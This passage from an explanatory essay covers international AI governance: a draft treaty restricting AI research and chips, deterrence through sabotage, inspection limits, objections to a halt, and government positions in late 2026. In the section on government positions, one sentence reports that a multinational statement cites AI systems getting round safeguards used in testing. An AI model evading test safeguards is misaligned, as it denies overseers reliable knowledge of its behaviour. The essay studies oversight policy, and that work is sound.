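This is why the draft also restricts knowledge. The restrictions cover research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods of training AI outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. A technical body would classify each kind of work as controlled (monitored) or prohibited. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Anyone who made a prohibited discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel. Work on particular uses,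 such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

### Deterrence through sabotage

Some strategists think fear of sabotage could restrain states without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with physical attacks on data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. The paper argues that the major powers are already in roughly this position, and suggests that they make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

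This kind of deterrence could begin sooner than a treaty because it requires no trust or inspectors, but each side must know how close the other is. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but an intelligence agency might mistake an ordinary training run for a decisive one, or miss the decisive one altogether. A state that expected sabotage would also have good reason to bury its computers, scatter them and keep its progress secret, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. Even if sabotage destroyed the machines, the researchers would still know what they had learned.

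The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would also allow countries to disrupt a project by force if sanctions fail. Before that, it would at least provide for inspections and give the suspected country a procedure for clearing itself.

### What inspectors could see

AI chips are the easiest part of the system to control. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. China is building its own supply chain, but inspectors could watch a few factories far more easily than millions of computers.

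Very large data centres are also hard to hide because they take up so much space and electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would have to combine sales records, interviews and tips from whistleblowers, who would get asylum under the draft.

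Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one did, so slow cables could largely prevent training. Inspectors might also measure power use or repeat a sample of the declared work. Controls built into the chips could eventually replace some inspections, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that outsiders can verify and audit some forms of limits on developing and releasing advanced AI.

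Part of this plan is already out of date. In August 2025, running existing models could plausibly do little to create superintelligence, so inspectors mainly had to detect training. By November 2026, METR thought AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Inspectors would now also have to check whether a running model was answering customers or designing its successor. Scher and colleagues accept that this would require more invasive controls.

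Ideas are much harder to detect. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Watching a few hundred people is feasible, but tens of millions may know the basics, and employment records don't reveal research by AI agents. Inspectors might notice an unfamiliar method used in a monitored training run, but they would probably miss a small group that tested its idea on a few chips and kept quiet.

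Nuclear safeguards work because a bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with the help of about 1,400 cameras. Even so, Iraq ran a secret bomb programme until 1991, partly at sites it had not declared. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

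The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. Small experiments with new AI algorithms would be similarly hard to monitor, whereas large training runs are more like nuclear programmes, which are easier to detect. An agreement on AI is therefore more credible while dangerous systems still need thousands of chips.

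Another weakness, specific to the 2025 draft, is that the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. A country could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and inspectors would have to be let in within 24 hours. But the executive council would first have to agree by consensus, and those two countries would be its initial members. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own intelligence services, but their agents might have no right to enter the site.

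### Objections to holding back

Critics object that honest countries would stop while dishonest ones continued. Tracking chips is a reasonable answer for large projects, since a cheater would have to hide a great deal of equipment, but it is a poor answer for algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and racing again.

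Another objection is that a body that knows where all the chips are, approves training and keeps track of researchers could serve an authoritarian government well. Scher and colleagues reply that racing is worse, because a group as small as one to ten people could control an obedient superintelligence and might then face no rivals. Their reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely soon. If it is decades away, the treaty's powers are the more immediate danger, and it would make sense to start with narrower ones.

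A halt would also lead to more deaths if more capable AI would have cured diseases. The draft preserves existing models and specialised research, so the loss would be smaller than under a ban on all AI, but specialised tools might not make the same discoveries as better general ones. The loss would grow the longer the halt lasted, and the draft doesn't specify exactly when it would end. It suggests conditions such as years of success in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Researchers could disagree for decades about whether they had met that condition, so a temporary halt could become permanent by default.

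Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. In the United States, a ban on publishing would conflict with the protection the government has given fundamental research since 1985. The courts have never settled whether a similar rule for nuclear secrets is constitutional. The rules would also be hard to write, because researchers can't obey them without knowing which methods are forbidden, but a precise list would show everyone else which methods work. Vague rules would avoid that but deter a lot of harmless research. The cryptographers' dispute with the NSA didn't raise this problem on the same scale.

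Scher and colleagues argue that the ban is necessary because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on chips ineffective. If they are right, a long halt has to include limits on research, but a pause of a few months doesn't, because algorithmic efficiency changes little in that time.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

AI companies have asked for more regulation than the American government wants to impose. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate plans. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three supported independent testing and an American-led body, but disagreed about Washington's role. The same month, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees and senior executives had asked the government to help build the tools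 for a slowdown. In early December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the three companies had called for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed the plan from Anthropic's Dario Amodei as regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. His suspicion is reasonable, since a small company would find it harder to pay for audits and wait three months, but the danger could still be real.

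The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that an agreement President Trump reached with technology executives in September relied mainly on self-regulation. It adds that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

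In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which called for compulsory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The statement cites recent cases of AI systems getting round the safeguards used in testing.

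At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted them to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

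Many poorer countries also want more access to AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build AI on its own terms, and participants at the summit proposed shared regional pools of chips. A treaty that only took chips away would have little to offer them. The nuclear treaty promised help with peaceful technology to countries without nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering members access to computing for permitted uses.

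A framework like the one Guterres suggested could begin with incident reports and shared tests even if the United States stayed out. But it could not limit training at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta without the US government's help, because all four are American companies.
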